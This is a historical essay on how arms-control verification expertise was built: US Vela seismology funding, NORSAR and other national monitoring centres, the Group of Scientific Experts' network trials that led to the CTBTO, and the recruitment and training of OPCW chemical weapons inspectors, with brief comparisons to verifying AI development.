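Vela's money is easier to trace than the people it trained. One of the students it paid for was Charles Archambeau, who went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1959. In AIP's *Charles Archambeau*, notes of an interview for the American Institute of Physics, he recalls that his geophysics class was one of the largest Caltech had ever admitted. Most of his classmates agreed they could not have afforded to study there without Vela. The Defense Department supported them as research associates, and as graduate students they worked on problems that interested the military and the CIA.

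Several of them became leaders in the field. Don Anderson later directed Caltech's Seismological Laboratory, and Nafi Toksöz founded a large geophysics laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A student who started a doctorate in 1959 would typically have finished it in the mid-1960s, after the negotiations that created the demand had ended. One man's memory of a strong class at a famous university isn't enough to show how much the whole profession grew.

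Vela also paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, about 120 stations in more than 60 countries. Before this, seismologists comparing recordings from two observatories often had to guess how much of the difference came from the instruments. The new stations all had the same kind of equipment, with accurate clocks, and recorded continuously. Maps of the earthquakes they located also helped to establish plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates. The data were therefore useful even to university scientists with no interest in arms control. But the network covered only the non-communist world, so it had no stations in the Soviet Union, the country the United States most wanted to watch.

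To detect weaker signals, engineers built arrays, which are groups of seismometers spread over an area. A wave from a distant explosion reaches each seismometer at a slightly different time. If analysts shift the recordings to line up the wave and add them, the signal grows while much of the random noise cancels out. The largest array, in Montana, had 525 seismometers across 200 kilometres.

Richards and Zavales judged that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a test ban as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network of 170 posts. This had taken about ten years, even with generous funding. Richards and Zavales also found that the biggest improvements came from monitoring real tests after the 1963 treaty, rather than from preparing for negotiations. Seismologists had plenty of practice, because the nuclear powers exploded about one device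 a week underground for the next thirty years.

Those tests also gave governments a reason to keep funding seismology when no comprehensive ban was in sight. *Seismology and CTBT Verification* explains that seismology became one of the main ways to learn what weapons a rival was developing. Intelligence agencies would have wanted that information even without a treaty.

The funding did not last. A committee of seismologists warned in the National Research Council's *Responsibilities and Requirements of a Growing Science* (1969) that Vela was sharply reducing its support for basic research and that the country should not waste the skilled people it had trained. The committee's field stood to gain from more money, but its concern was justified. ARPA's budget for seismic research and arrays fell from $31 million in 1970 to $12 million in 1973 and $8 million in 1979. Prices almost doubled over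 the decade, so the real cut was about 85%.

Universities suffered less than these totals suggest, because ARPA continued to give them around $6 million a year until 1983. Seismologists could also keep up their skills outside the monitoring programme by working in oil exploration or studying earthquake hazards. Getting them to return was harder. According to the National Research Council's 1997 report, many leading seismologists chose not to join a university programme that the Air Force ran in the 1990s because the programme's budget was so uncertain.

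### The national centres

Before Vela, the Air Force was already watching for foreign nuclear tests through a secret programme called Long-Range Detection. *Silencing the Bomb* dates its start to 1947. The unit that ran it became the Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC), which gave ARPA technical help with Vela and used the results in its daily monitoring. AFTAC could compare seismic data with other intelligence, but outsiders could not check most of its work. In 1971, researchers at a contractor's laboratory in Virginia showed that the surface-wave test worked for events below magnitude 4, but secrecy delayed the results' release for several years.

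*Earthquakes and nuclear war*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes Blacknest, where Britain monitors nuclear tests around the world. The site belongs to the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear weapons. British researchers developed their own medium-sized seismic arrays and set them up in Britain, Canada, India and Australia. Because Blacknest was part of a weapons laboratory, its seismologists had colleagues who knew how nuclear explosions behave, but their employer also had an interest in whether testing continued.

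Norway had no nuclear weapons and few seismologists, but its rock carried signals from Soviet tests well. In 1968 the country agreed to let the United States pay for a large array of seismometers in its south-east. The seismologists at the University of Bergen lacked the resources to run it, so Norway's defence research establishment built the array and the national research council set up a new organisation, NORSAR, to operate it. The finished array had 22 groups of seismometers across 110 kilometres. The agreement allowed NORSAR to share the data openly, so scientists from other countries could work with the data too.

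In 1976 ARPA announced that it would pay for only a smaller array. NORSAR's staff and American scientists responded by designing a compact array for recording events up to 3,000 kilometres away, and several other countries copied it. Ringdal and his two co-authors, who all spent much of their careers at NORSAR, present this history as a success. But they also describe many years of falling support from Norway's foreign ministry, which recently raised the annual funding back to about its 1999 level in real terms. NORSAR has used the increase to hire a new generation of staff and keep someone on duty around the clock.

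Norway needs these people because the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty leaves each state to decide for itself whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test. The treaty is not yet in force, but its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already collects data from a worldwide network and sends them to member states. After each of North Korea's six tests, NORSAR gave the Norwegian government a detailed assessment that the CTBTO's staff had no authority to provide.

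Sweden also used its defence research establishment. In 1962 it published a report by the seismologist Markus Båth on recordings of nuclear explosions, which apparently identified a Soviet underground test of 11 October 1961. Six stations in the new American network had also recorded that test, but in February 1962 newspapers still described a later explosion as the first Soviet underground test. Most people debating the ban in Washington seem not to have known about the evidence that Sweden, a small neutral country, had published. Swedish and Norwegian scientists later played leading roles in the Group of Scientific Experts, which organised the joint East–West trials of a monitoring network.

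The Soviet Union also had strong seismologists. It sent specialists in instruments, earthquake magnitude and wave theory to the talks in 1959, and its Defence Ministry ran a separate service to detect foreign tests. Soviet scientists also had experience with very large chemical explosions. In March 1960 they set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kyrgyzstan and reported that the seismic waves were as strong as those a five-kiloton nuclear explosion would produce in Nevada. Albert Latter, an American physicist, refused to accept this without more details. Richards and Zavales think the Soviet report was about right.

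### Experts who disagreed along national lines

More experts did not necessarily mean more agreement. In November and December 1959, American, British and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to discuss the new data from Nevada, and argued about instruments, statistics and which recordings to trust. Barth found in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that no Soviet scientist defended the main American seismometer and no American criticised it.

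One dispute concerned stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. Soviet scientists wanted to leave these stations out because their readings made the explosions look too small. The Americans wanted to use every station, and Tukey accused the Soviet side of distorting the numbers. The choice mattered because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so the weaker the waves from a one-kiloton explosion, the more earthquakes resemble it. The American figures implied about 25,000 such earthquakes a year worldwide, while the final Soviet figure was 3,000.

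Politics doesn't explain every position. Bethe strongly supported a test ban, but he helped present a theory that made one look harder to verify. Under this theory, exploding a bomb in a very large underground cavity might weaken its seismic waves by a factor of up to 300. The Soviet scientists attacked the theory but then admitted that it was sound in principle. Later experiments found a smaller effect, and such cavities proved difficult to build.

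Both sides also lacked data from the Soviet Union, the place that mattered most, because it had not yet held an underground nuclear test. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning all underground tests above magnitude 4.75. The next month the Soviet Union accepted this limit, provided that both sides also stopped smaller tests for a time. American experts estimated from tests in Nevada that an explosion of that magnitude had a yield of about 19 kilotons. Later formulas cited by Richards and Zavales give very different answers, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons.

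| Test site and date of estimate | Formula | Force at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, about 1960 | m = 3.9 + 0.67 log Y | 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, 1981 | m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | About 10 kilotons |
| Soviet site in Kazakhstan, 1992 | m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 2.5 kilotons |

The proposed limit would therefore have been about four times stricter for the Soviet Union than for the United States, and neither side knew it. Even the most skilled seismologists could not have corrected this without measurements from Kazakhstan.

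Other errors came from old or scarce data. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was close to zero. American estimates of Soviet earthquakes had relied on records from 1932 and 1936. When researchers used better records in 1962, their estimate of shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 fell from 100 a year to about 40.

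Some officials were slow to accept that monitoring had improved. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, published papers arguing that the United States could detect Soviet tests. In the university's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, he recalls resistance from "exceedingly conservative people", particularly at DARPA, which had paid for much of the research. Sykes testified to Congress at least five times. His university post made it much easier for him to disagree in public than it would have been for an AFTAC employee.

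### Three inspections or seven

By 1962 the argument was mostly about on-site inspections. The new data suggested that each year 10 to 15 events of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union would remain unidentified. The United States had wanted 20 inspections a year and came down to between 8 and 10 before the final deadlock at seven against Khrushchev's three. (The two sides were also stuck at seven and three in separate talks about automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory.)

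Suppose that a year has twelve doubtful events, one of them a secret test, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test site when they reach it. Three inspections would find the test 25% of the time, and seven would find it 58% of the time. If four of the twelve events were tests, three inspections would find at least one about 75% of the time, and seven would find at least one 99% of the time.

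Experts could work out such odds, but they couldn't say whether a 25% risk of exposure would deter a Soviet leader, or how much spying he should tolerate to reassure Washington. Three inspections might have been enough for someone who thought a useful weapons programme needed many tests, while even seven might have been too few for someone who feared a single important test.

The odds were also less certain than they look. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device in New Mexico, where seismologists had little experience of how seismic waves travel. They estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, when it was actually about 350 metres. Under rules the Soviet Union had proposed, the estimated depth would have classed the explosion as an earthquake. The estimated location was also too far off for inspectors to have searched the right place. In 1962 a US government panel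 thought that even under a comprehensive treaty with inspections, the Soviet Union could study most of the important principles of weapons design through tests too weak to detect.

Richards and Zavales doubt that a comprehensive ban could have won the necessary two-thirds of the US Senate, whatever number Khrushchev accepted. In July 1963 American negotiators in Moscow made a last attempt at a comprehensive ban. They tried to arrange for Frank Press, the only seismologist in their delegation, to meet his Soviet colleagues, but their hosts claimed that all of them were out of town or otherwise unavailable. A few days later the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and turned to a draft that covered only tests in the atmosphere, space and the sea.

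## How scientists from rival states tested a monitoring network before the treaty

Underground nuclear tests continued after 1963, and so did discussions about how to detect them. The disarmament conference in Geneva occasionally invited seismologists to present their latest work. In July 1973, delegations from Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden and the United States submitted papers on subjects such as measuring magnitude and distinguishing explosions from earthquakes.

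After the 1973 meeting, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two young researchers from Sweden's defence research establishment, decided that such meetings would never produce anything concrete. They came to want a permanent group with a consistent agenda and a clear mandate from governments, as Rodolfo Console recounts in *The GSE Story* (2025). Console attended the meeting and later represented Italy in the group. Seismologists from ten countries, including four nuclear powers, had already suggested in 1969 that 50 to 100 good stations could monitor underground tests. But somebody still had to choose the stations, agree what each would report and find out whether the system worked.

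### A narrow mandate

On 22 July 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts. It asked the group to describe a network of existing or planned seismic stations, the links that would carry their data, and the centres that would process it. The group did not have to negotiate a ban or decide whether the network would be good enough to verify one. That probably made it easier for governments that disagreed about a ban to send experts.

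Sixteen countries, including the United States, attended the first session in August 1976. The Soviet Union and Britain did not, but both had joined by the following summer. The group elected Ulf Ericsson of Sweden as chairman and made Frode Ringdal of NORSAR its scientific secretary. Experts wrote papers on parts of the problem, and Ringdal combined them into reports that everyone could accept.

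The first report, in March 1978, proposed more than fifty stations and two levels of data. Level I was a short list of measurements for each signal, such as when it arrived and how strong it was. A typical station would report ten or more signals a day. Level II was mainly the waveform, the full recording of how the ground moved. A station would send Level II data only if another country asked about a particular event.

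The experts had to ration waveforms because telex lines in the 1970s carried about 80 bits a second. But a country that received only measurements had to trust the foreign analyst who made them. With the waveform, its own seismologists could remeasure the signal and perhaps disagree with the analyst.

### The first two tests

The group began with small trials of data transmission and then held three worldwide tests. The figures come from Ringdal and colleagues and Console.

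| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | October to December 1984 | April to June 1991 | January 1995 to early 2000 |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 by the end |
| Seismic stations | 75 | 60 | 133 by the end |
| Data | Measurements only | Measurements and some waveforms, 3.1 megabytes a day | Continuous waveforms from the main stations, others on request |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington, Canberra | Arlington |

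In the first test, stations sent their measurements over the World Meteorological Organization's network for exchanging weather data. Three centres then calculated where and when each event had happened. The two-month test showed that the group had more work to do on equipment and common standards. It could not show whether countries would exchange waveforms, which was the more contentious question.

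The Soviet Union and its allies had wanted to proceed in small steps, and for many years Soviet experts had not attended technical workshops outside Geneva. This changed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In July 1986 the Soviet ambassador to the conference proposed that countries make much more use of waveforms. In May 1987 Soviet experts visited NORSAR to see its new compact array. A Norwegian diplomat who accompanied them said that Viktor Mikhailov, who later became Russia's minister of atomic energy, called the demonstration "amazing". Chinese experts had first visited NORSAR in September 1986.

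The two superpowers also began to take measurements at each other's test sites. For years some Americans had suspected the Soviet Union of breaking a 1974 agreement that limited tests to 150 kilotons, because P-waves from some explosions in Kazakhstan looked too strong. In 1988 each country set off an explosion at its own site while the other measured the yield there. The yields were similar, but the compact array in Norway measured a magnitude of 5.1 for the Nevada explosion and 6.9 for the one in Kazakhstan. NORSAR had also estimated the Soviet yield from a different kind of wave, and its estimate was consistent with the limit. Ringdal and colleagues write that the controversy over yields then ended. Their institution, NORSAR, had developed the successful method, but both governments could check it against the on-site measurements in Kazakhstan.

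With Soviet agreement, the experts redesigned their system around waveforms and tested it for seven weeks in 1991. Fewer countries took part than in 1984, perhaps because waveforms required better equipment. Four centres analysed the data separately and took turns merging their four lists of events into one. With one centre in Moscow and another near Washington, neither side depended on the other's analysis. But the four teams did much the same work, at considerable cost to their governments, and the experts concluded that the final system should have only one centre.

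They also needed better software to work out which signals came from the same event. Older programs guessed a location and then searched for combinations of signals that fitted it. NORSAR had developed another method in 1989:

1. Cover the Earth with a grid of points. (The global version had 2,562.)
2. Calculate how long a seismic wave would take to travel from each point to each station.
3. Check continuously whether stations have detected signals at the times that an event at one of the points would produce.
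4. Report an event when enough of the signals match.

An American contractor built a worldwide version of this method for the third test.

### The prototype data centre

Negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in Geneva in 1994, so the third test became a rehearsal for a real treaty. The United States hosted and paid for the single centre in Arlington, Virginia, which had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year. *Monitoring a CTBT* (Ringdal, 1996) says the centre had to process about ten times as much data as any existing seismic monitoring system. Over five years its analysts reviewed and published details of 99,212 events, more than 50 a day.

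The centre also tested a new way to estimate what a network can miss. Seismologists usually estimate the smallest event their stations could detect. Tormod Kværna of NORSAR helped install an experimental program that instead estimates the largest event that could have gone undetected at a given place and time. Analysts can then concentrate on the periods when a large earthquake or a noisy station might have hidden an explosion.

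Finding participants took much longer than the group expected, and some countries joined only after others gave them money or technical help. The plan was for 58 main stations and 93 auxiliary ones, but after a year the network had 42 and 85. Coverage was uneven, so many of the early conclusions applied only to selected regions. Some communication links were inadequate, and important parts of the system needed backups before it could reach the 99% reliability the group wanted.

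The group also wanted to locate each event to within 1,000 square kilometres, which still required a lot of calibration. The treaty later limited inspectors' searches to the same area. A larger error could send them to the wrong place, as the error in locating the 1961 explosion in New Mexico would have done.

During the test, the centre began accepting data from three other kinds of station: underwater microphones, sensors for very low-frequency sound in the air, and samplers that collect radioactive particles and gases. By the end, it had received data from more than 200 stations of all kinds.

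### From Arlington to Vienna

Console counts more than 50 nations that took part in the third test by running stations, supplying data or sending staff to the centre. Most contributed from home. Ringdal and colleagues count only about ten people from other countries who worked in Arlington alongside the Americans. One was NORSAR's chief analyst, Bernt Hokland, who was there for eight months in 1995 and later spent seven years as a lead analyst at the CTBTO's data centre in Vienna. Console recalls that many of the analysts and engineers who trained in Arlington went on to support the CTBTO's work. Neither he nor Ringdal and colleagues say how many, so the test clearly produced some experienced staff but may not have produced many.

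More people gained experience at participating stations and offices in their own countries. Ringdal reported in 1996 that the test had significantly improved skills at these offices and prompted countries to install better equipment.

The CTBTO opened in Vienna in March 1997 with nine people and had 95, from 45 countries, by the end of the year. A history published by the CTBTO (2013) describes how the organisation took over the work of the prototype centre in Arlington. The CTBTO selected ten trainees from ten countries for a first course at the centre, which stayed open until March 2000. The United States provided its software for free in four main releases, starting in May 1998. The second arrived three months late because the other members had to wait for US officials to settle export questions and approve the delivery.

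Comparing the seismic stations with the rest of the network gives some idea of how much the group's preparation helped. By the end of 1999, 14 of the 50 main seismic stations were complete or nearly so, compared with 3 of the 60 sound stations and 4 of the 80 radioactivity stations. The comparison is imperfect because many of the seismic stations existed before the treaty, but the CTBTO also says it started with them because their technology was the most mature. Engineers were still developing much of the equipment for detecting radioactive gases, and the first such system was not certified until 2010.

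The CTBTO in Vienna limits how long people may work there. When the first limits took effect, from about 2006, it had to replace nearly all its professional staff. Even so, according to its history, expertise gradually moved to the CTBTO from the member states, which had provided most of it at first.

### How each state reaches its own judgement

The treaty leaves states to judge suspicious events for themselves, whereas the IAEA's secretariat assesses whether states are complying. Stations send their recordings to Vienna, where computers look for events and analysts correct the results to produce a bulletin. Member states can receive both the bulletin and the original data. In many countries, these go to a national data centre, which can add recordings from its own stations and advise the government, as NORSAR does in Norway. These centres also maintain their countries' monitoring stations,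 so they are useful even when nothing suspicious has happened.

This arrangement suits rivals, because neither has to accept an international official's verdict. It is less helpful to a country without seismologists, which may not be able to interpret the data it gets. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) lists about 2,000 authorised users in 153 states. Another 34 signatories had no access to the data, and some with access made little use of it. Since 1999 the CTBTO has trained more than 12,700 station operators and staff of national data centres, and it holds about 30 training events a year for these groups. It also gives the centres software. The training figures measure attendance, not how many countries could challenge a larger power's account of a suspicious event.

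By mid-2025, 301 of the network's 321 planned stations were in place, and the CTBTO had certified 292 of them. The organization had 340 staff from 92 countries and a budget of $139 million for the year. The network now carries about 36 gigabytes of data a day, nearly 12,000 times as much as the 1991 test did.

North Korea's nuclear tests have been the most realistic trials of the network. At the time of the first test, in 2006, the network was only about 60% ready, but 22 of its seismic stations helped to locate the explosion within an area of 880 square kilometres. For the sixth test, in 2017, 189 stations narrowed the area to 109 square kilometres. The 2017 explosion was also much larger, which explains part of the improvement.

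### Why the group succeeded, and what it could not do

Ringdal and colleagues attribute the success of the third test to trust among the experts and strong political will to achieve a treaty. The group's leaders have also credited its long mandates, its freedom to manage itself, and the many scientific institutions that contributed staff and equipment. In *Monitoring a CTBT*, Ringdal also credits careful preparation, small trials before large ones, and evaluation by experts who knew the system well but did not run it. These are the views of people who led the work, and there was only one such group, so it is hard to tell which conditions were essential.

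The experts had time to build trust. Some who met in 1976 were still meeting in 1996, and delegations held receptions for each other between sessions. By the third test they were settling most questions easily. But ten years of meetings had not persuaded Moscow to exchange waveforms freely, and it agreed to do so only under a new Soviet leader. The group's main achievement in the difficult years may have been to keep a design and a team ready for when politics changed.

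Voluntary contributions paid for everything, so the experts could start without a treaty budget, but this made them depend on the richest participant, the United States. At $30 million a year, five years of the prototype centre would have cost it about $150 million. Few other countries could have taken over the funding if Congress had lost interest.

The experts also shared a civilian science, seismology. They tested their system mainly on natural earthquakes, which happen every day and reveal nothing about anyone's weapons. Both the US Geological Survey and the International Seismological Centre, which compiles worldwide earthquake records, used the third test's bulletins to improve their own. AI has no close equivalent. The power traces and logs that verifiers would most like to study come from companies' data centres, and many of them contain commercial secrets. Models with published weights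 come closest, but they would help rival experts practise auditing much more than compute accounting.

Despite good preparation, the treaty has not entered into force. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the Geneva talks ended in August 1996 without the required unanimity, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly. The assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, and it still lacks ratification by nine of them: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Five of the nine, counting the Soviet Union as Russia, had sent experts to at least one of the group's first four sessions, so years of technical cooperation evidently did not settle whether their governments wanted to be bound.

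The delay matters because the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. The United States has accused Russia and China of secretly holding very small tests, and late last year both Washington and Moscow threatened to resume testing. Russia and China deny the accusation, according to Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) warns that very small explosions at former test sites might go undetected, and recommends that the nuclear powers take voluntary steps to reassure each other. It cites a 2023 proposal by Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, for the United States, Russia and China to observe some of each other's experiments, using radiation detectors to confirm that they stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, as they are meant to. The three governments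 could do this before the treaty takes effect, but they would have to admit foreign experts to some of their most secret sites.

In August, The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that funding problems were threatening the monitoring work. The CTBTO nevertheless continues to prepare for inspections, although no state can request one yet. It keeps a list of about 240 trained "surrogate inspectors", most of whom have other jobs, and holds large field exercises every few years. The latest, in Namibia in November, involved about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

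## How chemical weapons inspectors were recruited and trained

The states that began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 had to create much of its inspectorate from nothing, because most chemists had never seen a chemical weapon. Seismologists, by contrast, could practise on earthquakes while they waited for a test ban. The states also had no fixed deadline, because the treaty would take effect 180 days after the 65th state ratified it. Soon after that, members would have to declare their weapons and chemical plants, and inspectors would have to visit them.

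### Preparing without a date

The signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to build the OPCW, and it first met in The Hague in February 1993. It eventually had 162 member states and took every decision by consensus (OPCW Preparatory Commission, *Final Report*, 1997). National experts met in about twenty groups on verification alone, covering subjects such as training, confidentiality and the make-up of inspection teams. Fewer than half of the signatories had a mission in The Hague, so officials regularly travelled to Brussels to brief the others (Moss, *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, 2001).

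The commission planned to hire its staff in two phases. It could employ 123 people while it waited for ratifications, and the 65th ratification would release money for another 106. The plan allowed for this as early as July 1994, but Hungary did not deposit the 65th ratification until 31 October 1996. By 11 April 1997, less than three weeks before the treaty took effect, the commission had filled only 175 of its 229 posts. Ninety-seven members had not fully paid their share of the second-phase budget, and together they owed more than a third of it. The commission budgeted about 146 million guilders over its whole life, or roughly $80 million at the time.

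The commission competed with its own members for scarce specialists. Moss notes that it hired experts from national delegations, which left fewer people to chair the expert groups.

Inspector training had to begin before the treaty took effect, which would happen 26 weeks after the 65th ratification. Training would take about 20 of those weeks, and recruitment took many months. An expert group was already discussing a general training scheme and individual states' offers of training in January 1996, according to an OPCW index of the commission's papers. The course began on 12 January 1997, ten weeks after Hungary became the 65th state to ratify.

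Staff also bought about 15,000 items of inspection equipment, and trainees were soon using three-quarters of them. The member states had agreed on specifications for many items, but in April 1997 they still had not settled the official list of equipment that inspectors could take on site.

### Lessons from trial inspections and Iraq

The commission could draw on experience from national trial inspections. Several governments had held these during the treaty negotiations, with experts testing the proposed procedures at sites in their own country. According to Moss, the trials showed that skilled chemists could detect violations, partly because it is very hard to remove every trace of a chemical from pipes and valves. At Nancekuke in Cornwall, British chemists found traces of sarin in an old experimental plant after about twenty years, even though workers had cleaned the system with steam twice.

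The hosts of these trials cooperated, so the trials could not show how inspectors would cope with a government that was hiding something. Inspectors faced such a government after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical weapons and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to make sure that it did. No standing body of chemical inspectors existed, so UNSCOM had to assemble its own teams. They found about ten times as many chemical weapons as Iraq had first declared.

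UNSCOM's inspectors compared production records to see whether chemicals had gone from civilian factories to weapons, and took samples of air, soil and water. The United States also flew a U-2 spy plane over Iraq for them, which gave UNSCOM better photographs than most governments could get. But UNSCOM had too few people who could interpret the photographs, and Rolf Ekéus, who led it, called its limited ability to do so a "severe bottleneck".

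At UNSCOM's request, Preparatory Commission staff joined technical discussions about inspecting Iraq's weapons and monitoring its chemical plants. Moss thinks this experience made the future inspectors more confident in their methods. However, UNSCOM worked in a defeated country under Security Council orders, whereas OPCW inspectors would visit states that had joined a treaty voluntarily and could leave it. UNSCOM later faced allegations that some of its American members were in contact with US intelligence. Moss links these allegations to UNSCOM's departure from Iraq and suggests they may have contributed to the strict standards of conduct for OPCW inspectors.

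### Who could apply, and what they earned

The OPCW mainly wanted people who had worked in chemical plants. In May 1997 it advertised for a second group of trainee inspectors in *Recruitment of Inspector Trainees for Training Group B*. Chemical industry specialists needed a degree in chemistry or chemical engineering and at least six years of hands-on experience in a plant, or ten years for the higher of two grades. Time spent in management, sales or government did not count toward the required experience.

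This requirement reflects the work at a civilian factory, where inspectors compare orders, production records and shipments with what the government has declared, and estimate how much the plant could make. This is the chemical counterpart of compute accounting. Someone who has run a plant is more likely to notice when the figures don't fit. Moss reports that the organisation assumed it should not recruit academic chemists, because they usually lacked the practical experience and small countries could not easily spare their university teachers.

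Munitions specialists needed a degree in science or engineering, training in chemical defence or equivalent experience, and at least six years of work with explosives and munitions. The advertisement also asked for practical experience handling chemical weapons agents. Very few people in the first two classes had any experience with chemical weapons, so the OPCW probably had to relax this last requirement.

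Qualified applicants were hard to find. Moss cites an early count of 342 applications, 244 of which the commission rejected because the applicants weren't qualified enough. For the second class, the OPCW wanted at least 40 munitions specialists, 39 industry specialists, ten paramedics and a doctor. In May 1997 it had shortlisted 48 industry specialists, but it had only nine munitions specialists in reserve and no applications from paramedics. Advertising more widely helped, and the OPCW eventually received up to 1,500 applications for the class.

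Inspectors at the lower grade, P-3, earned about $53,000 to $57,000 a year after tax in 1997, depending on whether they had dependants, and those at the higher grade, P-4, earned about $63,000 to $68,000. Trainees received roughly $2,500 to $3,000 a month plus a daily allowance. The OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)* vacancy notice for 2026 estimates pay at $8,727 a month, or about $105,000 a year. US prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so pay has roughly kept up with inflation. It is far below what leading AI companies offer.

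The requirements for inspectors have changed more than their pay. Applicants now need five years of relevant experience if they have an advanced degree, or seven if they have a first degree. Some research work counts as relevant experience for analytical chemists. A munitions specialist without a degree can qualify with certified training and eleven years of experience. All recruits must pass a fitness test that includes heat tolerance, because they may have to work in a fully sealed suit.

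### The first class

The first class of 148 trainees spent about 20 weeks on the course, much of it in 14 countries, including Finland, Switzerland, China and India. The OPCW's *Training of Group C Inspectors* (2004), which looks back on the early courses, explains that much of the material was new to most trainees. The organisation therefore relied heavily on the few states with experience of chemical weapons and on others with programmes for protecting people against them.

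Some of the governments that inspectors would be checking also helped to train them. Russia, which had the world's largest declared stockpile, hosted part of the course months before it ratified the treaty. An AI inspectorate would face a similar problem if it had to learn about large training runs from frontier developers. Spreading the chemical weapons course over 14 countries at least kept any one of them from controlling what the inspectors learned.

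OPCW documents give several totals for this class, which count different groups of people:

| Date | Number | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 148 | Everyone who started the course |
| May 1997 | 146 | Trainees on the course |
| May 1997 | 121 | Those whose countries had ratified the treaty |
| May 1997 | 114 | Those the OPCW had decided to appoint: 110 inspectors and 4 assistants, from 45 states |
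| January 1998 | 126 | Those it had recruited from the class by then: 122 inspectors and 4 assistants |

Two trainees had apparently left by May. Of the remaining 146, 25 were citizens of states that had signed the treaty but not ratified it. The Preparatory Commission could train them because it belonged to all the signatories, but the treaty allows only citizens of full members to work as OPCW inspectors. Seven of the 121 eligible trainees were on probation while they took the last part of the course, so the OPCW appointed 114. (By coincidence, 114 trainees were also still on the course at that point. The other 32 had gone home after the second of its three modules to prepare for inspections in the United States, which would begin in late June.)

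The total of 126 comes from an OPCW announcement of January 1998. That is more people than were eligible in May, so at least five of the 25 must have joined later. They probably included some of the seven Russians and six Iranians on the January list, whose governments had ratified in November. Training people from undecided countries was risky, but when those countries joined, the OPCW could hire inspectors who had already taken the course.

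The 126 people on the same list came from 48 countries. The largest group, 13, came from India, while five came from the United States and four from Britain. By then the OPCW had carried out 134 inspections in 22 countries.

### The next two classes

For its second class, the OPCW accepted only citizens of states that had ratified the convention before the course began. It advertised in May 1997, started training in January 1998 and finished at the end of May, so recruiting and training inspectors took a year even though the OPCW had done it once before. The January announcement gives the number of trainees as 79 and lists their nationalities, while the 2004 document gives 82. Three people may have joined late, but neither document explains the difference.

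By 2004 the organisation needed about 40 new inspectors and planned to train them in two groups. It had designed a course of 10 to 14 weeks, including two to four weeks of practical training in member states, but its members then refused to provide any new money for training.

| | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1997 | 1998 | 2004 |
| Trainees | 148 | 82 | 20 |
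| Length | About 20 weeks | About 20 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Main locations | 14 countries | 9 countries | The Hague, with four days in Britain |
| When hired | After training | After training | Before training |

The OPCW saved money by hiring the third class as staff before the course started, because it did not have to pay them daily allowances or send them home between training and employment. Its own staff taught nearly everything in addition to their normal work. Preparing the course took 570 working days, or more than 28 for each trainee, and staff wrote many of the 175 lectures outside office hours. Each trainee received 5,000 pages of material.

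The seven weeks covered the treaty, the chemistry of the weapons, protective equipment and each inspector's speciality. Trainees also took a three-day American safety course, because inspectors could not legally enter US destruction plants without it. They practised treating casualties and running radio communications at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory. The OPCW postponed detailed training for the two most demanding tasks, challenge inspections and investigations of alleged chemical attacks.

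All 20 trainees in the third class passed, and the first of them left on inspections soon afterwards. The organisation judged its own course a success, so that result is weak evidence about whether shorter training produced weaker inspectors. But unlike the first class, these new inspectors had the advantage of being able to join teams with colleagues who had been doing the job for years.

### Seven years and out

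The OPCW was also about to lose many of those colleagues. It describes itself as a "non-career organisation", and its 1999 staff rules limited service to seven years, a rule it began applying in 2003. The treaty requires it to recruit competent staff from as many parts of the world as possible, and regular departures open posts to people from countries that hold few of them. Turnover can also bring in people who have worked in industry more recently.

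The tenure limit covers nearly all professional staff except language specialists, according to *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023). The OPCW must therefore normally let a munitions expert go after seven years, though it can keep a translator for decades.

The number of inspectors leaving varies from year to year. According to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024), 35 inspectors, including 21 team leaders, reached the end of their service in 2023. That is equal to about a third of the inspector posts in the organisation's 2025 budget. The timing was especially bad because junior inspectors had had fewer chances to gain experience during the COVID-19 pandemic, so fewer people were ready to replace the team leaders.

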